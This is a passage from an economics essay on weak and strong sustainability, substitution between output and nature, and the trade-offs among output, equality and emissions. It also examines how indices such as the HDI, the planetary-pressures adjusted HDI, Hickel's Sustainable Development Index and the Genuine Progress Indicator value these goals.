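A formula under which enough growth makes up for any pollution fits what economists call weak sustainability. As Welsch explains, this view requires that the total stock of capital not shrink, but lets a country replace forests and fish with factories and roads of equal value. Strong sustainability requires that natural capital not shrink. It still allows one natural asset to replace another, so someone has to decide how many fish make up for a lost forest. Welsch considers the extreme position, that every asset should be preserved, untenable because it would forbid using any mineral or fossil fuel.

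How far one good can replace another depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between them is above or below 1. The table shows how many times as large output must become to make up for a loss of nature. It assumes a CES formula in which output and nature have equal weights and start at the same level.

| Elasticity | A quarter of nature lost | Half lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (average) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
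| 1.7 | 1.29 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 (product) | 1.33 | 2 | impossible |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | impossible | impossible |
| 0 (minimum) | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the elasticity of substitution between output and nature is above 1, enough output can compensate people for losing nature entirely. If it is exactly 1, output can make up for any loss except a total one. Below 1, output cannot make up for some partial losses either. At 0.4, for example, no amount of output makes up for losing more than 37 percent of nature.

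The values 1.7 and 0.4 are recent estimates. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) collects 735 results from 396 studies that asked people how much they would pay for benefits from nature, such as clean air or a forest to walk in. When income is 10 percent higher, people are willing to pay about 6 percent more, which is an income elasticity of 0.59. If preferences follow a CES formula, the elasticity of substitution is the inverse of this number, or 1.70 (95 percent confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22).

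The income elasticity for climate regulation alone was 0.76. The product implies an elasticity of 1, because its implied carbon price rises in proportion to output. These surveys therefore suggest that the product makes the carbon price rise somewhat too fast as a country gets richer.

The difference matters when governments value nature over long periods. The World Bank values the non-timber benefits of forests over 100 years, assuming that a hectare's value stays constant. Drupp and colleagues calculate that this total should be 40 percent higher, because forests are shrinking while incomes grow. The increase should be 72 percent with an elasticity of 1 and about 280 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. They also cite research in which limited substitutability raises the social cost of carbon by more than half. *Beneath the trees* (2025) finds that this cost is also highly sensitive to how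 easily producers can switch between inputs.

The lower estimate comes from an experiment by Drupp, Meya and colleagues. Their *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (2026) reports a median that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.4, and their *Complementarity Preferences* (2026) describes the design. About 1,500 people in Germany each divided a budget between themselves and tree planting in state forests 30 times, as the budget and the price of planting changed. People who see money and trees as easy substitutes will put everything into whichever is cheaper, while people who want both in fixed proportions will spend more on trees when planting becomes more expensive. Most participants were closer to the second pattern, whether the choices were real or hypothetical.

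Neither estimate is clearly more reliable. The surveys cover many countries and many benefits of nature, but their questions were hypothetical, and substitution has to be inferred from differences in income. The experiment recorded each person's choices directly, but it covered only one country and one small donation. Some participants may have split the money evenly because they thought it was fair, which would look like a strong preference for fixed proportions. Differences in income may explain part of the gap between the estimates. In the quarter of survey results with the highest incomes, the income elasticity was 1.91, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, although that figure is very uncertain.

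People also differ a great deal in how readily they accept substitution, so the fact that the product's elasticity of 1 lies between the two estimates is only weak support for it. In the German experiment, some people treated money and trees as nearly perfect substitutes and others hardly accepted any substitution. A planner who uses one average elasticity for everyone will undervalue nature, because the willingness to pay of people who resist substitution rises steeply as nature becomes scarcer than other goods, which pulls up the average. In one illustration, with market goods only 10 percent more plentiful than nature, average willingness to pay was 2.3 times as high as a single average preference would suggest.

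Defenders of strong sustainability can also object that none of these studies measures what they care about. Most surveys concern small local projects, so they reveal little about how people would value the last rainforest or a stable climate. People may also not know how much their food supply depends on insects and soil. If humans need some minimum of nature to survive, the elasticity can't be constant. Drupp's *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods* allows for such a minimum and finds an elasticity that starts at about 2 and declines over time.

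A minimum amount of nature that people need makes little difference as long as nature is plentiful. At recent growth rates, the value of nature relative to other goods rises by about 1.7 percent a year without a minimum. Under a formula from Drupp and colleagues, it would rise by 2.3 percent a year if people had twice the minimum, and by 7.6 percent if they had only a tenth more than the minimum. Someone who favours weak sustainability can reply that good policy would keep us well away from the minimum, so a constant elasticity is close enough. But a planner who relies on the product to choose that policy would get no warning that the minimum was near, because the product's elasticity stays at 1 however little nature is left.

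Researchers have also surveyed the public on how an index should combine its parts. The Ocean Health Index averages ten goals, including clean water, biodiversity and food. *How healthy is the human-ocean system?* criticised this average as an extreme case, because a gain on one goal can always fully offset an equal loss on another. Disque, Bos and Drupp (2025), in *Public Preferences for Index Aggregation Imply Lower Ocean Sustainability*, then gave people in twelve countries choices between pairs of goals and estimated the weights and the elasticity from their answers. People wanted unequal weights and less substitution than an average allows, which lowers the ocean's score. A similar experiment with output, equality and emissions could test whether people agree with the product's elasticity of 1.

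## Evidence on whether output, equality and low emissions conflict

A planner using the product would be willing to give up about 1.6 percent of output to lower the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.39, but would not need to if some policy raised both output and equality. Economists have mostly studied the three goals in pairs, though a few recent models cover a carbon tax's effects on output, emissions and inequality between households or generations together.

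### Does redistribution lower output?

Arthur Okun considered some loss of output from redistribution unavoidable, and in 1975 he asked his readers how much they would accept. The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reprints his example, in which the richest 5 percent of American families have about $45,000 a year after tax and the poorest 20 percent have about $5,000. Each rich family pays an extra $4,000, enough to give four poor families $1,000 each if nothing were lost. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, and the leak stands for administrative costs and for the work and investment that taxes and benefits discourage. Okun would accept a leak of 60 percent.

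A planner using the product should accept losing about 97 percent of the tax before it reaches the poor. In a large country, the average rank weight is 0.05 for the top 5 percent and 1.8 for the bottom 20 percent. The $4,000 tax on the top group therefore counts as a loss of $200, and $111 reaching the poor offsets it. The loss Okun himself would accept corresponds to an ε of about 0.4 in Atkinson's formula, well below the values of 1 to 2 that studies of tax systems mostly find.

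Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan describe Okun's leaky bucket as a way to elicit people's preferences. It doesn't measure how much is lost in real transfers. In *Can Equity and Efficiency Complement Each Other?*, Blank expects small losses when recipients cannot change their behaviour, when a programme's conditions limit the loss, or when the government subsidises something that raises later incomes. Schooling for poor children could even increase output.

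Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Does redistribution hurt growth?* (Christl, De Poli and Köppl-Turyna, 2024) cites a 2016 meta-analysis in which a Gini coefficient 10 points higher goes with annual growth 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points lower. It also describes a 2018 study by Berg and others, who found that redistribution did little harm to growth. Berg's group measured redistribution as the Gini coefficient for market income minus the one for disposable income. Christl and colleagues object that this difference includes pensions, many of which go to well-off people.

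Their alternative covers only households that receive more in benefits than they pay in taxes, and measures the share of these net benefits that goes to the poorest quarter of the population. In 2019 the share was 18 percent in Spain, 39 percent in the Netherlands and 53 percent in Denmark. Using data on 25 European Union countries from 2007 to 2019, Christl and colleagues estimate that moving from the Spanish share to the Dutch one would raise annual growth by about 1.1 percentage points in the short run. Christl (2025), in slides also titled *Does redistribution hurt growth?*, gives 1.6 points for a move to the Danish share. The gain comes through higher consumption and private investment. Growth is lower when more of the benefits go to pensioners or the richest quarter.

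These effects are suspiciously large. The eight main estimates in the slides imply a gain of 1.0 to 3.1 points for the move from Spain to Denmark, and the smallest is not statistically significant. The period also includes the euro crisis, which hit Greece, Italy and Spain hard for reasons that had little to do with who received benefits. The same regressions imply that a market-income Gini coefficient 10 points higher goes with growth 1.4 to 2.4 points faster. This is opposite in sign to the result in the meta-analysis and at least nine times as large.

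The new measure also captures who receives benefits, not how much a government redistributes. A country could score higher on it by cutting the pensions of the rich without giving the poor anything more. Using the older measure, which does capture the amount, Christl finds no significant gain in growth from redistribution in any of the eight estimates and a significant loss in two. In those two, each additional point by which taxes and benefits lower the Gini coefficient is associated with annual growth almost 0.3 percentage points lower.

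Whether such a cost lasts matters more than its size in any one year. Under the product, lowering the Gini coefficient from 0.31 to 0.30 is worth about 1.4 percent of output. A permanent loss of 0.28 percentage points of growth a year would cancel that gain in about five years, and the lost output would keep growing. With Okun's leak, the same transfer loses the same amount each year. Short-run estimates can't distinguish the two cases. The European evidence gives some support to moving benefits from well-off pensioners to poor households, as EcoAustria's *Does redistribution hurt growth?* recommends for countries such as Austria, Greece and Italy, but that evidence doesn't show that a larger welfare state would involve no loss of output.

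### Does equality raise emissions?

Giving money to poorer households could raise emissions, because a larger share of their spending goes to fuel, heating and other carbon-intensive goods. Sager (2019), in *Income inequality and carbon consumption*, measured this effect for the United States between 1996 and 2009. He matched more than 800 categories of household spending from a national survey with the carbon dioxide emitted in making and using the products, including emissions abroad. The resulting environmental Engel curve shows how a household's emissions change with its income.

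Household emissions rise with income, but more slowly at higher incomes. In 2009, an extra $1,000 a year added about 208 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a household with $30,000 and 146 kilograms for one with $150,000. Moving $1,000 from the second household to the first would therefore have added 62 kilograms. Rich households still emit far more in total, with the top tenth averaging 59.4 tonnes a year in Sager's data, but the effect of a transfer depends on how much each household's emissions change when its income changes.

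On Sager's curve, the emissions added by moving income from a richer household to a poorer one are proportional to the gap between their incomes. The average over all pairs of households therefore depends on the average income gap, which is also used to calculate the Gini coefficient. That gap was $55,300, and moving $1,000 from the richer to the poorer of two randomly chosen households added 28.5 kilograms of emissions on average, or 5.1 percent of the emissions that go with an average $1,000 of income. Household emissions would have been 1.5 percent higher if Americans had had Sweden's income distribution, and 2.3 percent higher with complete equality.

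Equality and low emissions conflict, but only slightly. Sager puts the climate cost of redistributing $1,000 at about 90 cents, using a social cost of carbon of $31 a tonne. With the two carbon cost estimates that De Ridder and Rachel use, it would be about $7 or $26. The after-tax Gini coefficient in Sager's data was 0.44, so complete equality would raise the product by 79 percent if output stayed the same. Even if total American emissions then rose by 2.3 percent, the emissions penalty would reduce the product by less than 1 percent at the higher carbon price.

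Sager assumes that people who receive more money will spend it as people who already have that income do, and that prices and technology stay the same. He also treats each dollar spent in a category as equally polluting. A $200 pair of shoes probably doesn't cause ten times the emissions of a $20 pair, so the true effect of redistribution is likely somewhat larger than his estimate.

Comparisons of whole countries suggest a much larger but very uncertain effect. Angel, Berthe and colleagues (2026), in *The inequality-emission dilemma*, studied 156 countries from 1995 to 2020. They separated redistribution through taxes and benefits from "predistribution", which makes incomes more equal before tax, for example through minimum wages or union bargaining. Their model compares each country with itself over time and removes changes common to all countries.

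| Change in emissions per person when the Gini coefficient falls by one point | Predistribution | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from what a country consumes | +0.7% | +0.9% |
| Emissions from what a country produces | +0.3% | +1.0% |

These results come from their benchmark model, and only the last figure is statistically significant, at the 10 percent level. For consumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for redistribution runs from a fall of 0.4 percent to a rise of 2.2 percent. Sager's estimate for complete equality is equivalent to about 0.05 percent per Gini point, which lies inside that range. Angel and colleagues conclude that predistribution raises emissions less than redistribution does. The estimates differ in that direction, but the differences are small compared with their margins of error.

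Their explanation is that people who earn more before tax gain status and bargaining power, which they can use to demand climate policies, whereas a benefit payment mostly gives them more to spend. *Inequality and climate change* suggests that the effect of equality on emissions changes as countries grow richer. In poor countries, inequality keeps many people from buying polluting goods, but in rich ones greater equality can lower emissions because a better-off median voter is more willing to approve strict environmental rules. Consistent with this, one long-run study that Angel and colleagues list found that greater equality in the United States went with higher emissions until about 1980 and lower emissions afterwards.

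Valade, Benzaquen and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth Inequality and Planetary Boundaries in a Stylized Agent-Based Model*, describe another way inequality could increase pollution. Investors in their model choose between a polluting sector and a clean one. The richest are assumed to feel immune to environmental shocks, so they keep putting money into the polluting sector, which raises its returns and attracts others. Above a certain level of wealth inequality, which most developed countries reach, the economy never switches to clean production. This result follows largely from the assumption about the rich, so the model shows only how an economy could get stuck with polluting production. The model also concerns wealth rather than income, and a government could make incomes more equal without changing who owns capital.

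Reducing inequality still raises the product even under the larger estimates. If emissions rose by 2.2 percent, the top of the confidence interval, the penalty at the higher American carbon price would lower the product by about 0.7 percent, less than half the gain from reducing the Gini coefficient from 0.40 to 0.39.

### Can output grow while emissions fall?

Economists call it relative decoupling when emissions grow more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when emissions fall while output grows.

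Emissions commonly grow more slowly than output, a pattern called relative decoupling. In the benchmark model of Angel and colleagues, a 1 percent rise in output per person is associated with a 0.57 percent rise in consumption emissions and a 0.37 percent rise in production emissions. The production figure may be lower partly because growing countries import more of their carbon-intensive goods. In high-income countries, both figures are about 0.45 percent.

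These estimates are compatible with emissions falling as output grows, because they leave out improvements that all countries share, such as cheaper solar panels, and hold each country's share of renewable energy constant. Growth of 2 percent a year would by itself raise a country's consumption emissions by about 1.1 percent a year, so emissions would fall only if cleaner technology cut them by more than that.

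According to Sager, average emissions per American household fell 10 percent between 1996 and 2009, from 37.8 to 33.9 tonnes, even when imports are counted. If each dollar of spending had caused the same emissions in 1996 as it did in 2009, average emissions would have risen 50 percent, from 22.6 to 33.9 tonnes. Improvements in technology therefore more than cancelled the effect of higher spending. But Sager measures technology by emissions per dollar, which also changes when prices do, and 2009 was a recession year. A fall of 10 percent in 13 years is also slow for a country that aims to stop emitting within a few decades.

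The product gives a planner little reason to hold back growth on account of emissions. If emissions rise by η percent for each percent of output, growth raises the score as long as

η × c × e < 1

where e counts all emissions. With η at 0.57, growth would lower the score only if the penalty factor were already below 0.17. In the United States, even at the higher social cost of carbon, 1 percent more output raises the score by more than 0.8 percent. A planner who wants lower emissions has to look for policies that reduce emissions per unit of output, and the cost of those policies decides how serious the conflict is.

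### A carbon tax with rich and poor households

*The Unequal Costs of Pollution* (Cantore, Di Bartolomeo and Gaudio, 2025) models the American economy with two kinds of household. A fifth of households live on wages and government transfers. The rest also save and own all the firms. In the model, a carbon tax on firms reduces emissions, but cleaner production costs money, so output and wages fall slightly.

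In the model, each household's well-being depends on its consumption minus the harm from greenhouse gases. The harm is the same for every household, so it takes a larger share of poor households' consumption. Cantore and colleagues calculated the best tax for different uses of the revenue. The last column of the table shows the model's welfare score, in which less negative numbers are better.

| Use of revenue | Tax rate | Output | Emissions | Owners' consumption relative to the poor's | Welfare |
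|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 1.002 | 1.00 | 1.29 | −108.7 |
| Free transfers between households | 2.0% | 0.996 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −69.9 |
| All to owners | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.58 | 1.32 | −74.4 |
| Equal amounts to everyone | 2.0% | 0.995 | 0.68 | 1.28 | −77.9 |
| All to the poor | 1.0% | 0.998 | 0.78 | 1.21 | −81.6 |

In a model where the government can transfer any income it likes, equality and low emissions don't conflict. The government sets a carbon tax equal to the social cost of carbon and uses transfers to make everyone's consumption equal. Emissions fall by about a third, and output by only 0.6 percent. But everyone in the model works a fixed number of hours, whatever the taxes and benefits, so redistribution can't reduce output by discouraging work. The lack of conflict between equality and low emissions therefore depends partly on leaving out the conflict between equality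 and output.

The conflict returns when the government can redistribute only the revenue from the carbon tax. If that revenue goes to the poor, the government has a reason to allow some emissions so that it can tax them. The best tax rate is then 1 percent, less than a third of the best rate when owners receive the revenue. Consumption becomes more equal, but emissions fall by 22 percent instead of 42 percent.

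Giving the tax revenue to owners scores higher on the model's welfare measure than giving it to the poor, even though it widens the gap between them. The poor end up better off than with no tax because they gain so much from cleaner air, though they would do better still if they received the revenue. Which option scores higher depends on how cheaply firms can reduce pollution. When Cantore and colleagues made clean production 3.5 times as expensive, giving the revenue to the poor scored higher.

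The case for accepting a wider gap to lower emissions also depends on how much harm pollution does. Without a tax, the harm in the model equals about 24 percent of average consumption, far above the 0.7 percent of world output that the formula of Golosov and colleagues gives for the carbon in the air in 2021. With less harm, the case would be weaker.

Under the three-factor product, applied to the same figures with the plain index and inequality measured by consumption, the best of the three ways to return the revenue depends on how much emissions without a tax would lower the score. Giving it all to the poor scores highest if the reduction is less than about 9 percent, and giving it all to the owners scores highest if the reduction is larger. Equal payments never score highest. For the United States, the lower estimate of the social cost of carbon that De Ridder and Rachel use implies a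 penalty of 7 or 8 percent, and the higher one implies 22 to 26 percent. Two planners with the same concern for equality could therefore give the money to different groups because they disagree about climate damage.

### A carbon tax across generations

A carbon tax costs people money now, while most of the benefit comes later. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) studies this conflict in a model with 12 generations alive at any time, five years apart. The climate can pass a tipping point, beyond which damage rises sharply, and nobody knows in advance exactly where it lies. Kübler and colleagues trained a neural network to solve the model for a range of tax rules at once, then used a second statistical model to predict how each rule would affect every generation. This let them search for the rule with the highest total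 welfare, counting 40 generations equally.

They first considered a tax that rises with cumulative emissions and returns the revenue in fixed shares, with the largest share going to the youngest adults. They then let the government choose the shares, as long as no generation ends up worse off than without the tax.

| | No tax | Fixed shares | Chosen shares, nobody loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate at the start | 0 | about 35% | about 0.5% |
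| Average warming after 150 years | 3°C | 2.7°C | just under 3°C |
| Worst damage, share of GDP | over 15% | about 5% | under 12% |
| Largest loss to a generation | – | up to 5% | none |
| Gain to the last generations | – | about 4.8% | about 1.4% |
| Gain in total welfare | – | 1.6% | 0.42% |

Gains and losses are measured in consumption, so a 5 percent loss is as bad as consuming 5 percent less throughout life. With fixed shares, people well into their working lives when the tax begins lose the most. The youngest adults at that time already gain.

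Choosing the shares protects the older generations but eliminates about three quarters of the total welfare gain. The remaining gain is mostly insurance against the worst outcomes. The policy avoids the conflict between generations largely by doing much less about the climate, since the tax starts close to zero and average emissions hardly change.

The model makes this hard to avoid because the government has to pay out each period's revenue to people alive at the time. Later generations gain a lot from an ambitious tax but can't share that gain with those who pay for it. A government that could borrow now and repay out of later taxes might be able to compensate the losers without giving up so much of the tax. When Kübler and colleagues also let the tax depend on how polluting production is and how close the climate is to the tipping point, the total gain rose only from 0.42 to 0.45 percent.

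A planner using the three-factor product could easily overlook the losses in the first version of the policy. The Gini coefficient compares people's incomes in the same year, so it doesn't reflect that someone who started work in 1985 loses 5 percent while someone born in 2100 gains almost as much.

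## National indices that multiply or subtract, and what their rankings show

The best-known indices for comparing countries combine income, inequality and pollution in ways similar to the three-factor product, though they don't use that exact formula. Some multiply, while others start from a sum of money and subtract the cost of pollution.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 to draw attention to health and education as well as national income. Since 2010 it has been a geometric mean:

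HDI = (L × S × I)^(1/3)

L stands for life expectancy, S for schooling and I for income per person. Each runs from 0 at a lower bound to 1 at an upper bound. *The sustainable development index*, by the anthropologist Jason Hickel, lists the bounds as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for income. Income is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same amount to I. Schooling is the average of two fractions: the years adults have spent in school divided by 15, and the years a child can expect to spend in school divided by 18.

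Costa Rica's figures for 2015 show how the calculation works.

| Component | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, 79.6 years | (79.6 − 20) ÷ 65 | 0.917 |
| Schooling | average of the two fractions | 0.713 |
| Income, $14,086 | ln(140.86) ÷ ln(750) | 0.747 |
| HDI | cube root of the product | 0.788 |

According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Iceland now ranks first and Norway second (IceNews, *Iceland, Norway and Denmark make top five most developed societies*, 2026). China ranks 74th with a score of 0.813, and India ranks 127th with 0.700 (Shen, *China enters very high human development group*, 2026). India's score is exactly the minimum for the "high" category, which it has entered for the first time.

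The inequality-adjusted HDI lowers each component for inequality before multiplying them together. It uses Atkinson's index with ε = 1 instead of the Gini coefficient. For incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, Atkinson's equality factor is 0.75, so a country with that income distribution and no inequality in health or schooling would lose 9 percent of its HDI, compared with 16 percent if the Gini coefficient were used.

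Because the index uses geometric means both across people and across components, the order of averaging makes no difference. Statisticians can therefore take incomes from one survey and schooling from another without matching the two for each person. For the same reason, the index can't show whether the people who are poor are also the ones who die young, the weakness that Seth's indices were meant to correct. A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so the UN's statisticians add a year to everyone's schooling before they measure how unequal it is.

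### What the HDI implies about a year of life

The HDI can stay the same when life expectancy falls, provided that income rises enough. The formula implies that the income needed to make up for one year of life is about

y × ln(y/y₀) ÷ (life expectancy − 20)

where y is income per person and y₀ is the lower bound on income. For Costa Rica this comes to about $1,170, or 8 percent of income. For Norway, with an income of $67,028, it is about $7,000.

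Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated the monetary value of an extra year of life implied by the version of the index that UNDP had just introduced. The value was only $0.51 in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3 percent of average income there, and $5.51 in Liberia, but about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. A policy that shortened the average life in Zimbabwe by a year but raised average income by 52 cents would have increased the country's score.

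Ravallion traced most of this to the switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, which lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. With an arithmetic mean and the current bounds, a year of life would be worth about 10 percent of income everywhere, or about $18 in Zimbabwe.

The lower bound on income also mattered a great deal. In 2010 it was $163 and Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so the country's income component was close to zero. Because the index multiplies its components, even a tiny addition to one near zero raises the score by a large percentage. With today's bound of $100, the same income and a life expectancy of 47 would have given a value of about $3.70. That is still very little, but changing the bound alone would have made it seven times as large.

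Francisco Rodriguez, head of research at the UN office that produces the index, replied in *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa* (2010). He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and is not a utility function or a social welfare function. Income adds very little to capabilities, he argued, once people have food, clothing and shelter. In his view, the enormous ratio between Qatar and Zimbabwe therefore reflects how little another dollar adds to capabilities in Qatar, not what a life is worth.

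He also defended the geometric mean with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. Such a country should give more weight to health than before, but an arithmetic mean keeps that weight the same. With the geometric mean, a fall in life expectancy from 60 to 50 years raises the value of an extra year by a third.

Ravallion points out a tension in this defence in his reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010). How easily one component can replace another is a matter of trade-offs, so someone who changes the formula to limit substitution can't also hold that the trade-offs are irrelevant. I think he is right.

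Calling the HDI a measure of capabilities doesn't make the figure for Zimbabwe more believable either, because 52 cents doesn't expand what a person can do as much as a year of life does.

The economist Sudhir Anand objected that an extra year of life should count the same, in index points rather than dollars, in a rich country as in a poor one. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* explains that the arithmetic mean meets this condition and the geometric mean doesn't. With an arithmetic mean, another year adds 0.005 to any country's score.

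Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index by Satya Chakravarty, which also limits substitution. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI gives more sensible rankings. The trade-offs matter more to a planner who maximises the index, because the planner will look for the exchanges that raise it most. The HDI's implied value for schooling is strange, as it is for health. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion found that the value of extra schooling was many times its economic return.

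### Multiplying by a factor for planetary pressures

In 2020, UNDP added an experimental version that multiplies the HDI by an adjustment factor, A:

A = ½ × (1 − carbon/69.85) + ½ × (1 − materials/152.58)

Carbon is a country's carbon dioxide emissions per person, in tonnes. Materials are its material footprint, the tonnes of crops, fuels, ores and minerals extracted anywhere in the world to supply each person. Both maximums are record highs, Qatar's for carbon and Guyana's in 2000 for materials.

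In UNDP's worked example, Iceland has an HDI of 0.949, carbon emissions of 10.8 tonnes per person and a material footprint of 34.8 tonnes per person. The carbon part of the adjustment is 0.846 and the materials part is 0.772, so their average, A, is 0.809. Multiplying the HDI by A gives an adjusted index of 0.768, which is 19 percent lower.

High-consuming countries can stay near the top because the maxima are far above what almost any country consumes. By Shen's figures, India emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the world average is 4.5. Moving from India's level to the world average would lower A by less than 0.02. Averaging the two parts also lets low domestic emissions offset heavy use of materials. A tonne of carbon dioxide counts as much as 2.2 tonnes of materials, a ratio that depends entirely on one year in Qatar and one in Guyana.

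The adjustment still changes many countries' ranks substantially. In the first edition, according to a 2021 Brookings commentary, Norway fell 15 places from first, the United States 45, Australia 72 and Singapore 92, but Ireland rose one place and Switzerland kept its position.

Hickel considers those last two results absurd. In *The limits of the UN's Planetary pressure-adjusted HDI*, he notes that Switzerland's material footprint of 32 tonnes is nearly five times what industrial ecologists consider sustainable. He recalculated the index with maximum values of 38 tonnes for carbon and 48 for materials, the highest left after removing probable data errors. Ireland's score fell from 0.83 to 0.64 and Switzerland's from 0.83 to 0.58, and countries such as Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and Panama rose to the top.

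He also objects to using the worst observed country as the standard. If some country began to emit 100 tonnes per person and UNDP raised the maximum to match, Iceland's score would rise from 0.77 to 0.79 without any change in Iceland. Chirag Dhara and Soumyajit Bhar make a similar point in The India Forum's *Problem with the Planetary-Pressures Adjusted HDI* (2025). They compare the index to calling a car safe at 150 km/h in a 60 km/h zone because another car is doing 240.

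UNDP designed the index more to create incentives than to judge whether countries are sustainable. It describes the factor as a discount for inequality between generations, parallel to the existing discount for inequality within a generation. It wants countries to compare their own scores over time, and it warns that the index doesn't reflect their historical responsibility for emissions. The high maxima are less of a problem for that purpose. If Iceland halved its carbon emissions, its score would rise by 0.037, equal to about seven years of progress at the global HDI's pre-2020 pace.

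That reply doesn't cover the use of the index to rank countries. In 2026 UNDP introduced a separate Nature Relationship Index, which Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) describes as assessing whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. Countries with low and with very high human development have almost the same average score, 0.62 and 0.61, but for different reasons. People in the poorer group live closer to nature and do less damage to it, while the richer group has more public open space in its cities and stronger protection for habitats.

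### Hickel's Sustainable Development Index

Hickel's index divides a development score by a measure of ecological overshoot. The development score is the HDI, except that income above $20,000 per person doesn't count. He argues that countries can achieve long lives and good schooling below that level, and that income is the component most closely tied to emissions.

Overshoot, a, compares a country with limits of 1.74 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 6.8 tonnes of materials per person. Each figure is divided by its limit, any result below 1 counts as 1, and a is the geometric mean of the two. The divisor is then

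1 + (exp(a) − exp(1)) ÷ (exp(4) − exp(1)) when a is at most 4, and a − 2 above that

The penalty is mild at first and then steep.

| Overshoot | Divisor | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (within both limits) | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 75% |

Costa Rica used 1.19 times its share of materials and 1.53 times its share of carbon in 2015. The geometric mean of these ratios, a, is 1.35, which gives a divisor of 1.02 and lowers the country's development score from 0.848 to 0.830, the second highest in the world. Norway, which ranked first on the HDI that year, scores about 0.20 on this index.

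Hickel's ranking contradicts his description of the index as one of strong sustainability, in which good performance on development can't compensate for high ecological impact. Cuba comes first with 0.859, although it exceeded both limits and emitted about twice its share of carbon. Sri Lanka stayed within both limits but scored 0.825. Cuba's longer lives and higher income made up for its overshoot. Any formula that divides one score by another allows such trade-offs. UNDP's index also allows them, but it penalizes pollution by a different amount.

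The emissions penalty is very high. The next table applies a test like Ravallion's to Iceland, using Hickel's data for 2015, which count emissions from what people consume. It shows how far life expectancy or income could fall without lowering each index if Icelanders emitted one tonne less carbon dioxide per person.

| Index | Years of life | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| UNDP's index, official maxima | 1.7 | $6,300 |
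| UNDP's index, Hickel's lower maxima | 4.9 | $16,000 |
| Sustainable Development Index | 10.4 | $34,000 |

UNDP's index implies a value of $6,300 per tonne of emissions, almost seven times the higher of the two social costs of carbon that De Ridder and Rachel use, even though it looks lenient in the rankings. Under Hickel's stricter index, a planner should accept Icelanders living ten years less, or losing 80 percent of their income, to cut emissions by one tonne.

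Hickel could answer that no country has to make that exchange, since it can replace coal with wind power without shortening anyone's life. This supports reading his ranking as a description of which countries combine long lives with low consumption, but it doesn't justify using the formula as a goal to maximise. The limits also involve choices. The carbon limit depends on a temperature target and an accepted risk of missing it, and Hickel acknowledges that giving every country the same limit per person sets aside the argument that rich countries should have a smaller share.

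### Consumption minus costs

The Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare and the Genuine Progress Indicator measure welfare in money. The economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb proposed the first in 1989, and the organisation Redefining Progress developed the second from it in 1995. Both start with household spending, adjust it for inequality, add the value of things like unpaid housework, and subtract social and environmental costs.

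The Genuine Progress Indicator has usually adjusted for inequality by dividing consumption by the Gini coefficient relative to a base year. The American coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418 after 2010, according to *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026). With 2010 as the base, this rise lowers adjusted consumption by 4.3 percent. Multiplying consumption by one minus the Gini coefficient instead would lower it by 3 percent.

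Because the indicator divides by the Gini coefficient, adjusted consumption can fall when only the richest gain, which few users are likely to expect. If total income and consumption rise by 1 percent and the whole gain goes to the very top, a coefficient of 0.40 rises by 0.006, or 1.5 percent, so adjusted consumption falls. In a large country this happens whenever the coefficient is below 0.5. The indicator therefore fails Amiel and Cowell's test in most rich countries, even before it subtracts for pollution.

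The main dispute has been about the environmental costs. Many studies found that these measures levelled off or fell in rich countries from the 1970s or 1980s while GDP kept growing. In 1999 and 2000, the economist Eric Neumayer argued that the widening gap between the measures and GDP might be an artefact of how the studies calculated two of the costs.

To account for long-term damage, such as climate change, the early studies put a charge on each year's energy use and added the charges from all earlier years. Suppose a country's emissions cause 100 dollars of future damage every year. A measure that subtracts the full harm of each year's emissions should subtract 100 dollars every year. If it also adds the earlier charges, it subtracts 3,000 dollars in the thirtieth year, although the country pollutes no more than before. Adding past charges makes sense only if each charge covers a single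 year's harm and the harm continues, because otherwise the measure counts the same damage repeatedly.

The other is the use of oil, coal and gas. Some studies assumed that the cost of replacing them with renewable energy rises by 3 percent a year. At that rate, a country that burns the same amount of fuel every year has a depletion cost 2.4 times as high after 30 years and 4.4 times as high after 50. Neumayer criticised this assumption, and it looked even less plausible as solar and wind power became cheaper.

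Some later versions subtract only the cost of each year's own emissions, using an estimate of the social cost of carbon. This removes the accumulation, but the result then depends on the chosen estimate. Older national studies still influence the debate. In 2013, Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues combined existing results for 17 countries and found that global progress per person had peaked in 1978. Because they relied on those earlier studies, Neumayer's doubts also apply to that date.

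### Two proposals from 2026

Majumder, Ray and Santra (2026), in *Redefining GDP*, correct GDP for inequality and for emissions separately. For inequality they use the income share of the top tenth and that of the bottom half:

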